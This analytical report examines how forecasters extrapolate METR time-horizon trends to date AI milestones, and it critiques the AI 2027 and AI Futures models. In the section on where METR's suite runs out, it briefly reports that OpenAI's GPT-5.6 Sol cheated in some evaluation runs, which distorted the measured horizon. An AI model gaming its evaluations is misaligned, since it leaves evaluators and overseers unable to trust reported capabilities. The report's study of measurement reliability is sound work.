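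No time horizon is enough to reach this milestone. An AI might be able to plan and direct all of that work and still fall short, because people had kept running the power plants and had never built the robots. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. Forecasters who disagree about how long adoption will be delayed have a real disagreement about the future, which a purely cognitive milestone would hide. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She thought the milestone possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable, so the milestone may have no clear date even in hindsight.

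*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also replaces the single number for cognitive ability with a profile of ten scores. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. For each faculty, testers would give the AI private tasks that were not in its training data, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The AI's score for that faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

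An average can hide a serious weakness. A system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 20th in memory averages 91 (own arithmetic), but Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Cotra's explanation of why agents lagged on long, open-ended projects in early 2026 fits this view. She pointed to weaknesses in learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, both of which fall under faculties on the list. Under the profile approach, the date of a milestone would depend on the last required faculty to reach the needed level, and a forecaster would need ten trends instead of one.

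Those trends do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their human sample is also better suited to a broad notion of AGI than to an SC, which is compared with the best engineer at an AI company. They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately. They also say that a profile cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do. A forecaster using a profile to date an SC would still have to account for cost, speed and large codebases, as Lifland and Jurkovic did.

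## Extending the trend beyond the longest measured tasks

The longest task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite takes a person less than 30 hours. Forecasters' thresholds run from one work-month to 125 work-years, so no measured task can confirm the last part of any path. The furthest starting point that METR's suite supports is the "at least 16 hours" it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The doublings left from there are (own arithmetic, log2 of the threshold divided by 16 hours):

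- one work-month (167 hours): 3.4
- one work-year (2,000 hours): 7.0
- ten work-years (20,000 hours): 10.3
- 125 work-years (250,000 hours): 13.9

METR measured about eight doublings in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a forecaster who requires ten work-years extends the trend by more doublings than that. The 16-hour horizon is also measured at 50% success, while most thresholds for SC and AC use 80%. According to Naam, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which puts every 80% threshold two doublings further away than it would be from 16 hours.

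### Where the suite runs out

Metavert reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR called the Mythos Preview result the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The 95% interval for that result runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. One work-month is 4.3 doublings above the bottom of that interval and 1.6 above the top, so at a doubling time of four months it is six to 17 months away (own arithmetic).

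METR's suite was already short of tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' time horizons that year. The tasks' topics are public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger version nearly saturated.

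METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how poorly the suite measures horizons at this level. METR reported a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. The lowest figure is 3.9 doublings short of one work-month, and the highest already exceeds it (own arithmetic). The estimates differ so much because they depend on a handful of runs. On METR's curve with a slope of β = 1, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours passes 16-hour tasks 41% of the time, compared with 82% for a horizon of 71 hours and 94% for 270 hours. With five such tasks and six runs on each, that means about 12, 24 or 28 passes out of 30 (own arithmetic), so a difference of about four passes separates a horizon of under two work-weeks from one of more than six.

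In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which let the suite measure longer horizons, but their update also includes more tasks that require judgement. In one test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If a longer suite has more tasks of this kind, the measured horizon could level off because the tasks changed, even if the models improved as fast as before.

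### Choosing the window

A doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. The table uses four published doubling times to extrapolate to a 50% horizon of one work-year, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. The last three columns are this report's own calculations.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Months to one work-year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
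| 2019 to 2025, original paper | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | 49 | April 2030 |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold | 30 | September 2028 |
| Later readings, 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold | 28 | July 2028 |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold | 20 | November 2027 |

The doubling times of 131 and 89 days come from the same data in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), fitted over different time windows. METR calculated them before its March correction, so the corrected doubling times would be slightly longer. The choice of window moves the forecast date by more than two years.

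A trend fitted over a long window averages over many models, so one lucky result hardly affects it. But it is a good guide only if progress in 2026 resembles progress in 2020, and so far progress has been faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. At one doubling every 7 months, the frontier would have reached four hours in June 2027 (own arithmetic), but Mythos Preview reached it more than a year earlier.

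Trends fitted to short windows have forecast better, but they depend heavily on the newest models, whose horizons METR measures least precisely. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from one hour to 12 hours in a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Replacing the 12 hours with the low end of Opus 4.6's 95% interval gives a doubling time of 5 months, and the high end gives 2 months (own arithmetic).

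Errors in the human times also distort a trend more when it is measured over a short period. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in METR's estimates could distort how much progress sped up in 2025. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, Opus 4.6's horizon would be six hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 4.6 months instead of 3.3. The horizon has doubled around 14 to 16 times since GPT-2 in 2019, so losing one doubling would barely change the trend over that whole period (own arithmetic).

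The easy stretch that Fithian found cannot explain the speed since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because all of that growth took place above 30 minutes.

It is less clear that the faster trend holds outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. This uncertainty matters less for an AC, which only has to code, than for TED-AI.

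### The time-horizon-extension model

*AI 2027*'s forecasters had to make these choices in April 2025, with far fewer measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon-extension model is a simulation that draws a value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates when an SC arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The inputs are:

- **Current level:** an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.
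- **Threshold:** a median of ten work-years for Lifland and 1.5 work-months for Jurkovic.
- **Doubling time:** a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. They weighed 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.
- **Shape:** Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each doubling taking 10% longer.
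- **Cost and speed:** 4 months added for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper.
- **Unreleased models:** 1.2 months subtracted, because companies have better models than the public does.
- **Help from AI:** a rate of progress that rises as AI takes over more of the research.

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. With the same threshold and doubling time, the simple formula gave April 2031. Putting his medians through the model by hand shows that most of the difference comes from the shape of the trend and from AI speeding up progress. The table assumes that AI gradually raises the pace of progress to 4.75 times its 2024 level, as Lifland's estimates imply (own arithmetic).

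| | No help from AI | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | July 2031 | July 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | July 2028 | December 2026 |

Either assumption alone moves the SC date three years earlier. Lifland's date of August 2027 lies between the two dates in the right-hand column, as expected given that he considered the two shapes equally likely.

In May 2025 Lifland revised the model after criticism from Peter Johnson, and the median moved to February 2029. He reran the simulation with each change separately and reported how each one affected the median.

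| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier at longer horizons, instead of having a fixed chance from the start | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Software's starting share of progress raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
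| New forecasts for growth in labour and in compute | none |

The effects add up to 21 months (own arithmetic), while the median moved by 18 months. The effects overlap, and each is accurate only to within a month or two.

The largest change is in how AI labour affects research progress. In the April model, AI directly multiplied the speed of software progress. In the revised version, labour and compute combine into research effort, and each doubling of total effort so far brings the same amount of progress. If a field has used 100 researcher-years, the next 100 bring as much progress as the 200 after that. AI labour has to keep growing just to maintain the pace, so it speeds up the last doublings much less.

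The 18 months came entirely from rethinking a part of the path for which there were no data, not from a new horizon measurement or threshold. The interval also widened, running from April 2026 to 2052, while the most likely year moved only from 2026 to 2027.

Forecasters could soon check the early part of the path. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A reader replied that *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve put the horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5.2 reached 66 minutes that December, almost two doublings short (own arithmetic). Yet the AI Futures Project later graded the forecast against a central trajectory from the scenario instead of that curve, and found the horizon slightly ahead of schedule. The same forecast therefore included paths that were about two doublings apart by the end of 2025.

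### What a month-long task would be

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's two reasons for choosing one work-month as its reference point. The first is Ngo's account of what a one-month AGI could do. The second is that a new employee takes roughly a month to learn the job and become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might pick up the background a job requires in the same way. The second reason depends on what the month of work involves. New employees learn by asking colleagues, reading old discussions and having their mistakes corrected, and METR's self-contained tasks include none of this.

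Under METR's current rules, a month-long task would have to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide and that a program can score. Very little of what people do in a month meets both conditions. A suite made only of such tasks would measure how well AI handles unusually isolated projects, and an AI could reach a one-month time horizon on it while still falling well short of what an AC needs.

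Adding colleagues would make the tasks more realistic but the scores harder to compare. Someone would have to play the manager, and a more helpful manager would raise the measured horizon. METR could have another AI play the manager, but the horizon would then depend on that AI too.

Timing people would be expensive in either case. If METR needed three successful attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks, and half of all attempts failed, it would need about 30,000 hours of skilled work, or 15 work-years (own arithmetic). Each attempt would take at least a month. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, it would rise by about a fifth in that month (own arithmetic).

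Automatic scoring creates a further problem, which a lead author of the original paper raised in METR's January note. Any task that a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, and companies train heavily on such tasks. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own training teams do.

### What could bend the trend

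The recent speed may come from increasing reinforcement learning compute faster than total compute, which can't continue indefinitely. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have lately grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. To use invented numbers, a company that devotes 2% of its compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by moving compute from other uses, but one that already devotes half can only double it before having to wait for its total compute to grow.

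Longer tasks also give less practice for the same computing time. AI Futures Project gives the example of video games that take ten hours each, so that a billion games take ten billion hours. Lifland and Jurkovic gave slowing growth a 10% chance, noting that each longer horizon might require a large amount of training on tasks of that length. People manage long projects by using general skills such as planning and splitting up the work, and if AI acquires those, longer tasks would need little extra practice. The horizons measured so far are not enough to tell which of these will happen. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it does not use an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. When only the early part of such a curve has been measured, small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

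Slower growth in compute would lengthen every doubling and delay the later forecasts most. In their other forecasting method, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute growth would halve from 2029, when companies could no longer increase their investment as quickly, and that growth in the number of researchers would slow at about the same time. If all progress slowed to half its previous rate in January 2029, the 4-month trend would still reach a work-year in July 2028, before the slowdown. The 7-month trend would be at only about 460 hours when the slowdown began, and would reach a work-year in mid-2031 instead of April 2030 (own arithmetic).

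The trend could also accelerate. In its November investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a 4-month doubling time would fall to 2.1 months (own arithmetic), though the 4-month readings may already include some of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, it will last only as long as companies can keep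 increasing their spending that quickly.

### Evidence in place of long tasks

With company records of agents' work, researchers don't need to build new tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

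These figures are enough for a rough horizon. METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two success rates determine it. Placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives (own arithmetic):

- March: slope 1.0, 50% horizon 51 minutes, 80% horizon 13 minutes
- October: slope 0.66, 50% horizon 2.2 hours, 80% horizon 16 minutes

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Forecasters using 50% and 80% thresholds would draw opposite conclusions from the same records. The 80% figures are weak because they lie far below the length of the two-hour tasks used to calculate them. Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so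 the match is partly luck.

Such records have their own biases. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average even if the agents stayed the same.

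OpenAI's staff survey measures something closer to a milestone than any time horizon does. Researchers were asked what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Under Kokotajlo's definition, AC arrives when a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI. The survey question is similar, though teams include people who are not engineers and the answers were hypothetical. Repeating the survey every few months would show movement towards AC without requiring a threshold in hours.

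Companies also publish accounts of single long projects that their agents completed. One finished project can show that a length of task is possible, but it is weak evidence about the horizon unless the company also reports the failures. On METR's curve with β = 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a work-month task about 9% of the time (own arithmetic: 16 / (16 + 167)). A company that started a dozen such projects would expect to finish about one, even with no progress beyond Mythos Preview. To use the project as a measurement, a forecaster would need to know how many attempts the company made, how often people stepped in, and how long a competent person would have taken. An outside evaluator could collect all three if companies registered their long projects before the agents began.

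## Whether time horizons become unbounded in finite time

Lifland gave a 45% chance to a path on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On this path, the horizon becomes infinite on a calculable date, whereas with a constant doubling time it would keep growing but stay finite. The forecasts shift by years depending on whether a real time horizon could behave even roughly like this.

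### The date when the curve becomes infinite

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D, and each later doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the previous one. The doublings take D, D × r, D × r² and so on, and the first n of them together take D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r). As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so even an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time:

**T = D / (1 − r)**

To find the horizon after t months, set the time for n doublings equal to t. This gives r^n = 1 − t/T. Solving for n and putting the result into H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon, gives

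**horizon = H0 × (1 − t/T)^(−k), with k = ln 2 / ln(1/r)**

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with D = 4.5 months and r = 0.9. With these values (own arithmetic):

- T = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, which leads to December 2028
- k = 0.693 / 0.105 ≈ 6.58
- horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The table compares this path with one that has a constant doubling time of 4.5 months (own arithmetic). Neither column includes help from AI in AI research.

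| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (5 work-years) |
| December 2028 | 256 hours | infinite |

The 10% path climbs from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in only about five weeks, and it becomes infinite about four months after passing 1,000 (own arithmetic).

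Lifland calls this acceleration "inherent" to distinguish it from acceleration caused by AI helping with AI research. The simulation includes the second kind in every run, so growth accelerates even in the runs labelled exponential. The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist who reviewed the model's code, objected that the label hides this. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to make it clearer.

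### Why doublings might get easier

The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system seems to have no finite horizon, so the group concludes that the trend must at some point rise faster than any exponential. When METR published its first results, Kokotajlo gave the example of an AI that reliably completes tasks that take people ten years. He found it hard to believe that it would still fail at 160-year tasks, and that the four doublings in between would take another two years.

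Kokotajlo also argued that an AI that manages tasks up to some length but fails at longer ones must lack a skill that starts to matter at that length. Many skills matter even for short tasks, fewer become necessary only after a day or a week, and hardly any become necessary only after several years. An AI that gains skills at a steady rate would therefore lengthen its horizon faster and faster. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 new skills become necessary between one hour and ten hours, ten between ten and 100 hours, and five between 100 and 1,000 hours. An AI that gains ten skills a year would take two years for the first tenfold increase, one year for the next and six months for the third. That corresponds to r = 0.81, a steeper curve than the one in *AI 2027* (own arithmetic: 0.5^(1/3.32)). Nobody has counted the skills, so the argument supports acceleration without giving its rate.

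Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar comparison with people, for whom the difference in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than that between one-day and two-day tasks. A work-month is 4.4 doublings longer than a workday, so with r = 0.9 an AI would need 0.9^4.4 = 63% as long to go from a one-month time horizon to two months as from one day to two (own arithmetic). But they doubted that the comparison carries over to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

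In reply, titotal suggested that the opposite might even be true for language models, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks. An amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a year-long job usually takes someone with years of experience. This doubt is reasonable for models that learn mainly from existing text. It is weaker if companies train models by having them practice long tasks, but that practice gets more expensive as the tasks get longer.

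The forecasters dropped one of their arguments after titotal's critique. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training, and that accounting for this makes superexponential growth more likely. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training run ended, and xAI's Grok 3 after one month. But if two models with these delays come out 24 months apart, their training ended 30 months apart (own arithmetic), so progress between them was slower than the release dates suggest.

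### Better than people, or successful every time

The argument that AGI must have an infinite horizon depends on the definition of the horizon. A relative horizon would be the longest task length at which an AI does at least as well as skilled people, so an AI that does better at every length has an infinite relative horizon by definition. METR's horizon is absolute, the task length at which the AI's success rate falls to 50%, however well people do.

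Suppose skilled people complete 40% of one-year tasks and 20% of ten-year tasks, while an AI completes 60% and 30%. The AI is more reliable than the people at both lengths, but its 50% horizon on a METR-style curve is only 2.1 work-years (own arithmetic). Its absolute horizon would be infinite only if its success rate stayed above 50% however long the task.

Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote that the horizon stays finite as long as success falls with task length, and METR's human baseliners also succeed less often on longer tasks. The forecasters add that horizons might still become extremely large, which would give some support to superexponential growth, but they are unsure how relevant this is to the range they are forecasting.

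METR leaves out failed human attempts when it measures how long a task takes, which makes the absolute scale even harder to interpret for very long tasks. In a discussion of METR's first results, one commenter cited Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved after working on it for about seven years. By METR's rules it would be a seven-year task, although many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that failed at an equally hard conjecture would therefore not be failing at something people can reliably do in seven years. The commenter thought that an AI with a 50% horizon of ten years on METR's scale would probably already be an AGI.

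Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He concluded that there are two consistent ways to define the horizon. Under one, the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. Under the other, some unknown finite horizon already matches the best humans and counts as AGI. After the exchange, he was less convinced by the argument from definition and more interested in the argument from skills.

Steady exponential growth eventually reaches any finite horizon, such as the one work-year Kokotajlo later chose as the threshold for an AC, but it never reaches an infinite one. An infinite threshold is therefore not in itself a reason for forecasters to expect an earlier date, and under steady exponential growth it would make the forecast later. Forecasting an earlier date requires evidence that doubling times shorten before the threshold is reached.

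The physicist who objected to a 125-year threshold on the AI Futures Project's blog also rejects infinite horizons, arguing that any AI, however intelligent, is a finite system. Moving blocks can be a task of any length, depending on the number of blocks, so an infinite horizon would require infinite energy. One could also measure chess puzzles by the time a grandmaster needs to solve them, and chess programs do not solve infinitely long puzzles even though they are far better than any grandmaster.

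The physicist is right about the absolute horizon, but his objection does not rule out a period of superexponential growth on the way to a finite limit. When another reader mentioned the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, the physicist agreed that it briefly grows superexponentially before running out of fuel. The thresholds for SC and AC are finite, so such a period would be enough to bring their dates forward.

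### Kokotajlo's toy model

Kokotajlo replied to the physicist with a toy model, which the physicist then restated to check his understanding. It plots performance on a task against the time spent on it. A person's performance is h0 + h × t, and an AI's is a0 + a × t. The AI starts higher because it knows more off the top of its head, but the person improves faster with extra time. The lines cross at

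**crossing time = (a0 − h0) / (h − a)**

The AI does better on any task shorter than the crossing time, and the person does better on longer ones. Suppose the AI starts 20 points ahead and the person gains 10 points a day. If the AI gains 5 points a day, the person catches up after four days. If it gains 8, the person catches up after ten days, if it gains 9, after 20 days, and if it gains 10, never (own arithmetic). The AI's relative horizon becomes infinite although its performance rose only modestly.

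Whether the horizon becomes infinite depends on how the AI's rate of gain improves. If the rate rises from 5 by one point each year, the horizon goes from four days to infinity in five years, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so r = 0.5. If the AI instead closes half of the remaining gap to the person's rate each year, the horizon doubles once a year and never becomes infinite (own arithmetic). In this toy model, the horizon becomes infinite only if AI overtakes people at making use of extra time, rather than catching up ever more slowly.

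The physicist doubted that the lines on the graph should be straight. METR does not measure the quality of work over time, and as far as he knew, it gave AI a fixed computing budget on each task. Studies that vary the budget find that success rises only with the logarithm of computing power and then levels off. He expected the same of people, and thought even Einstein would reach a ceiling if given 100 years.

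Flattening curves would change how quickly the crossing time grows, but they would not keep the relative horizon finite, because an AI that starts ahead of people and has a higher ceiling can be ahead at every length. Data would help more than further argument. In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo said he was eager to see how steeply AI models' performance rises with time spent, and how far that is from human performance. He thought the answer could change his view a lot in either direction.

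### A curve that ignores its starting point

The formula for T contains D and r but not the starting horizon H0. titotal pointed out that an AI starting with a horizon of a nanosecond therefore becomes infinitely capable on the same date as one starting with an hour. A Reddit user reran the forecasters' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for an SC was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

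A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is 35.8 doublings below 15 minutes. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay every milestone by more than 13 years. In the formula with r = 0.9, the same change delays Lifland's threshold of ten work-years by only eight months (own arithmetic).

Peter Johnson, whose criticism led to the May 2025 revision, had found the same problem. In runs with shrinking doubling times, the time horizon always becomes infinite after ten times the starting doubling time. The forecasters' 80% interval for that doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so in most of these runs the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months. Runs with shrinking doubling times make up 40 to 45% of the total, so Johnson argued that they largely determine the median, regardless of current AI capabilities.

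Lifland first replied that medians between 2027 and 2035 are very different results, but he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably for very low starting horizons. He said the chance of superexponential growth should depend on the horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon a lot should also lower that chance. His revised model gives a 25% chance that doubling times shorten from the start, and a chance of starting to shorten later that rises with the horizon.

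The model misapplies the curve by setting the first doubling at 4.5 months whatever horizon the simulation starts from. If the doubling time depended on the horizon, an AI with half the starting horizon would first need a doubling of 5 months (4.5 / 0.9), and one that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 159 extra years (own arithmetic). The nanosecond test therefore doesn't refute superexponential growth, but it does show that the forecast responded too little to ordinary measurement errors. If the horizon in March 2025 had really been 7.5 minutes, the original model would have reached Lifland's threshold less than a month later, when the delay should have been five months (own arithmetic).

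The next objection was that past data cannot show which curve is right. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results, they fit almost equally well. On the first, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, and the horizon became infinite before 2030. On the second, growth also sped up, but the horizon reached only a few months by 2030, passing Jurkovic's SC threshold in mid-2029 and Lifland's in mid-2031. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They thought the second curve less plausible if growth is superexponential at all, but the data neither support nor contradict that opinion about the future.

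A graph the group had published to illustrate its forecast added to the confusion. Its caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling, while the model used 10%. The forecasters conceded that the graph did not represent typical runs of their model.

### What happens in five weeks

titotal found the end of the curve especially implausible. An AI with an 80% horizon of 1,000 work-years might complete about 40% of tasks ten times as long. On this curve, a new AI would complete 80% of them five weeks later. Compute, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the forecasting model counts AI's help with research separately. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would also need 33 years to finish a single 1,000-year task.

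A person who takes on a very long task learns along the way, perhaps by studying for another degree or finding a mentor. In titotal's view, the equivalent for an AI is a new model with new data and new training, which takes much longer than five weeks. This is an argument against applying intuitions about people to AI, but it would be much weaker if AI systems could improve while working. Kokotajlo lists the lack of this ability among the plausible remaining limitations of current AI.

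Lifland and Kokotajlo had already argued, in reply to titotal's original critique, that the case for superexponential growth is strongest at long horizons. Going from 100 to 1,000 years seems much easier to them than going from one day to ten days, but they are less sure whether going from one week to ten weeks is easier. The revised model therefore delays the acceleration in many runs. As titotal noted, the delay also removes some of the evidence for superexponential growth, because a speed-up in 2024 cannot support a curve that only starts accelerating later.

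The forecast stops at the threshold, so it does not depend on the last five weeks. The 10% path reaches one work-year after 34 months, when each doubling takes five weeks, and ten work-years after 37 months, when each takes three and a half weeks (own arithmetic). The forecasters still have to defend doublings that fast, and this is a strong claim, because it means a company could double the length of task its AI handles about once a month without any help from the AI.

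### Whether the recent speed-up is the start of it

Horizons have grown faster since 2024, as they would on an accelerating curve. In the December update, Kokotajlo nevertheless leaned against reading the speed-up as evidence of such a curve, because other benchmarks had also sped up and nobody expects those to follow a superexponential path. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning could explain a speed-up across many tests at once, and if so, growth should slow again. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that this was the speed-up he expects a year or two before horizons become infinite.

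Johnson added that the forecasters were counting the speed-up twice. Their model already assumes that AI has been making research faster, which on its own would shorten the doubling times that METR measured. The same data cannot then also show that doublings are inherently getting easier. Lifland replied that the two effects are separate and might both be real. That is true, but the measurements do not show how much of the speed-up comes from each.

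The formula can be tested against published doubling times. On an accelerating path, the doubling time is always a fixed share, 1 − r, of the time left until the horizon becomes infinite. With r = 0.9 and no help from AI, it should therefore fall by 1.2 months every year, from 4.5 months in March 2025 to 3.3 in March 2026 and 2.1 in March 2027 (own arithmetic). The published doubling times for 2026 range from about three to four months, depending on the period they cover, so they fit this curve and a constant doubling time about equally well.

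The frontier 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about four hours in March 2026. Those four doublings took 13 months. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they would have taken 15.5 months if each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, and 18 months if the doubling time stayed constant (own arithmetic). The forecasters therefore set the starting doubling time too high. But a constant doubling time of a little over three months fits the two measurements as well as any accelerating curve does. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's tasks also does not show difficulty levelling off at the long end.

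The difference between the paths becomes large only in 2027, when the horizons are too long for METR's current tasks. Kokotajlo worried that METR might have given up measuring horizons by then, because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and to time, and that nobody would be able to tell steady growth from growth heading to infinity.

### How far the shape moves the date

The table shows how much the dates depend on the reduction per doubling. It starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaves out AI's help and the extra time for cost and speed (own arithmetic).

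| Reduction per doubling | Ten work-years reached | Horizon infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | April 2031 | never |
| 5% | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% | July 2027 | September 2027 |
| 20% | January 2027 | January 2027 |

A co-author of METR's original paper said the paper left out such a forecast because it would have been too speculative. A forecaster's choice between a 10% and a 20% speedup in doublings depends almost entirely on prior beliefs. In the table, the dates for a ten-work-year horizon differ by 15 months between those two values and by 22 months between 5% and no speedup.

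The doubling difficulty growth factor in the later AI Futures Model has the same role as r, but it applies to the effective compute that each doubling needs, not to months. If effective compute grows steadily, the formulas above still hold. If its growth slows, the same number of doublings takes longer and the horizon becomes infinite later. METR's January note on the limits of its method says there is a good argument that the horizon will eventually be infinite, but little data on how superexponential the growth will be. Changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone can move the first AC from 2028 to 2050.

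Kokotajlo tested the effect on his own forecast in December 2025. With an exponential trend and his other settings unchanged, his forecast date for AC was 2034, five years later than with the superexponential trend he prefers. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. The simple formula from the start of this report also gives early 2030, since going from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 49 minutes to his threshold at the time, three work-years, takes 12.8 doublings, or 51 months from November 2025 (own arithmetic). Most of the five-year difference therefore comes from combining a constant doubling time with the slower historical pace.

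The curve's shape mattered less in the group's older model. With Lifland's median settings, that model forecast an SC in January 2027 on the superexponential path and in September 2028 on the exponential one, a gap of 20 months. AI sped up research much more in that model, which shortened the later doublings on either path. After the group weakened that effect, the forecast depended more on the curve's shape. With Lifland's median settings, the new model still has doublings that get easier as effective compute grows, and it forecasts an SC at the end of 2031.

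In their reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated that someone who is sure that doublings do not get easier, but who accepts the rest of the 2025 model, should still give an SC more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's revised models gave roughly 25 to 40%.

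## Carrying one threshold over to several milestones

A horizon threshold for the automated coder (AC) gives a date for that milestone only. The AI Futures Project does not choose horizons for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), TED-AI or superintelligence, which also need places on a scale. Its AI Futures Model of December 2025 moves from horizons to effective compute, the training compute a company would need to match a given AI system using today's methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it rises when a company buys more chips or finds better methods.

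### From dates to effective compute

The forecasters find the AC date in five steps:

1. They simulate AI progress on a path where only humans do the research, which gives an amount of effective compute for each date.
2. They use this path to turn the trend of horizon against date into a trend of horizon against effective compute.
3. They extend the new trend to the horizon they think an AC needs, and read off the effective compute there.
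4. They fit a curve for the share of coding that AI can automate, so that it reaches 100% at that amount.
5. They run the simulation again, now with AI helping the researchers, and note when effective compute reaches the AC amount.

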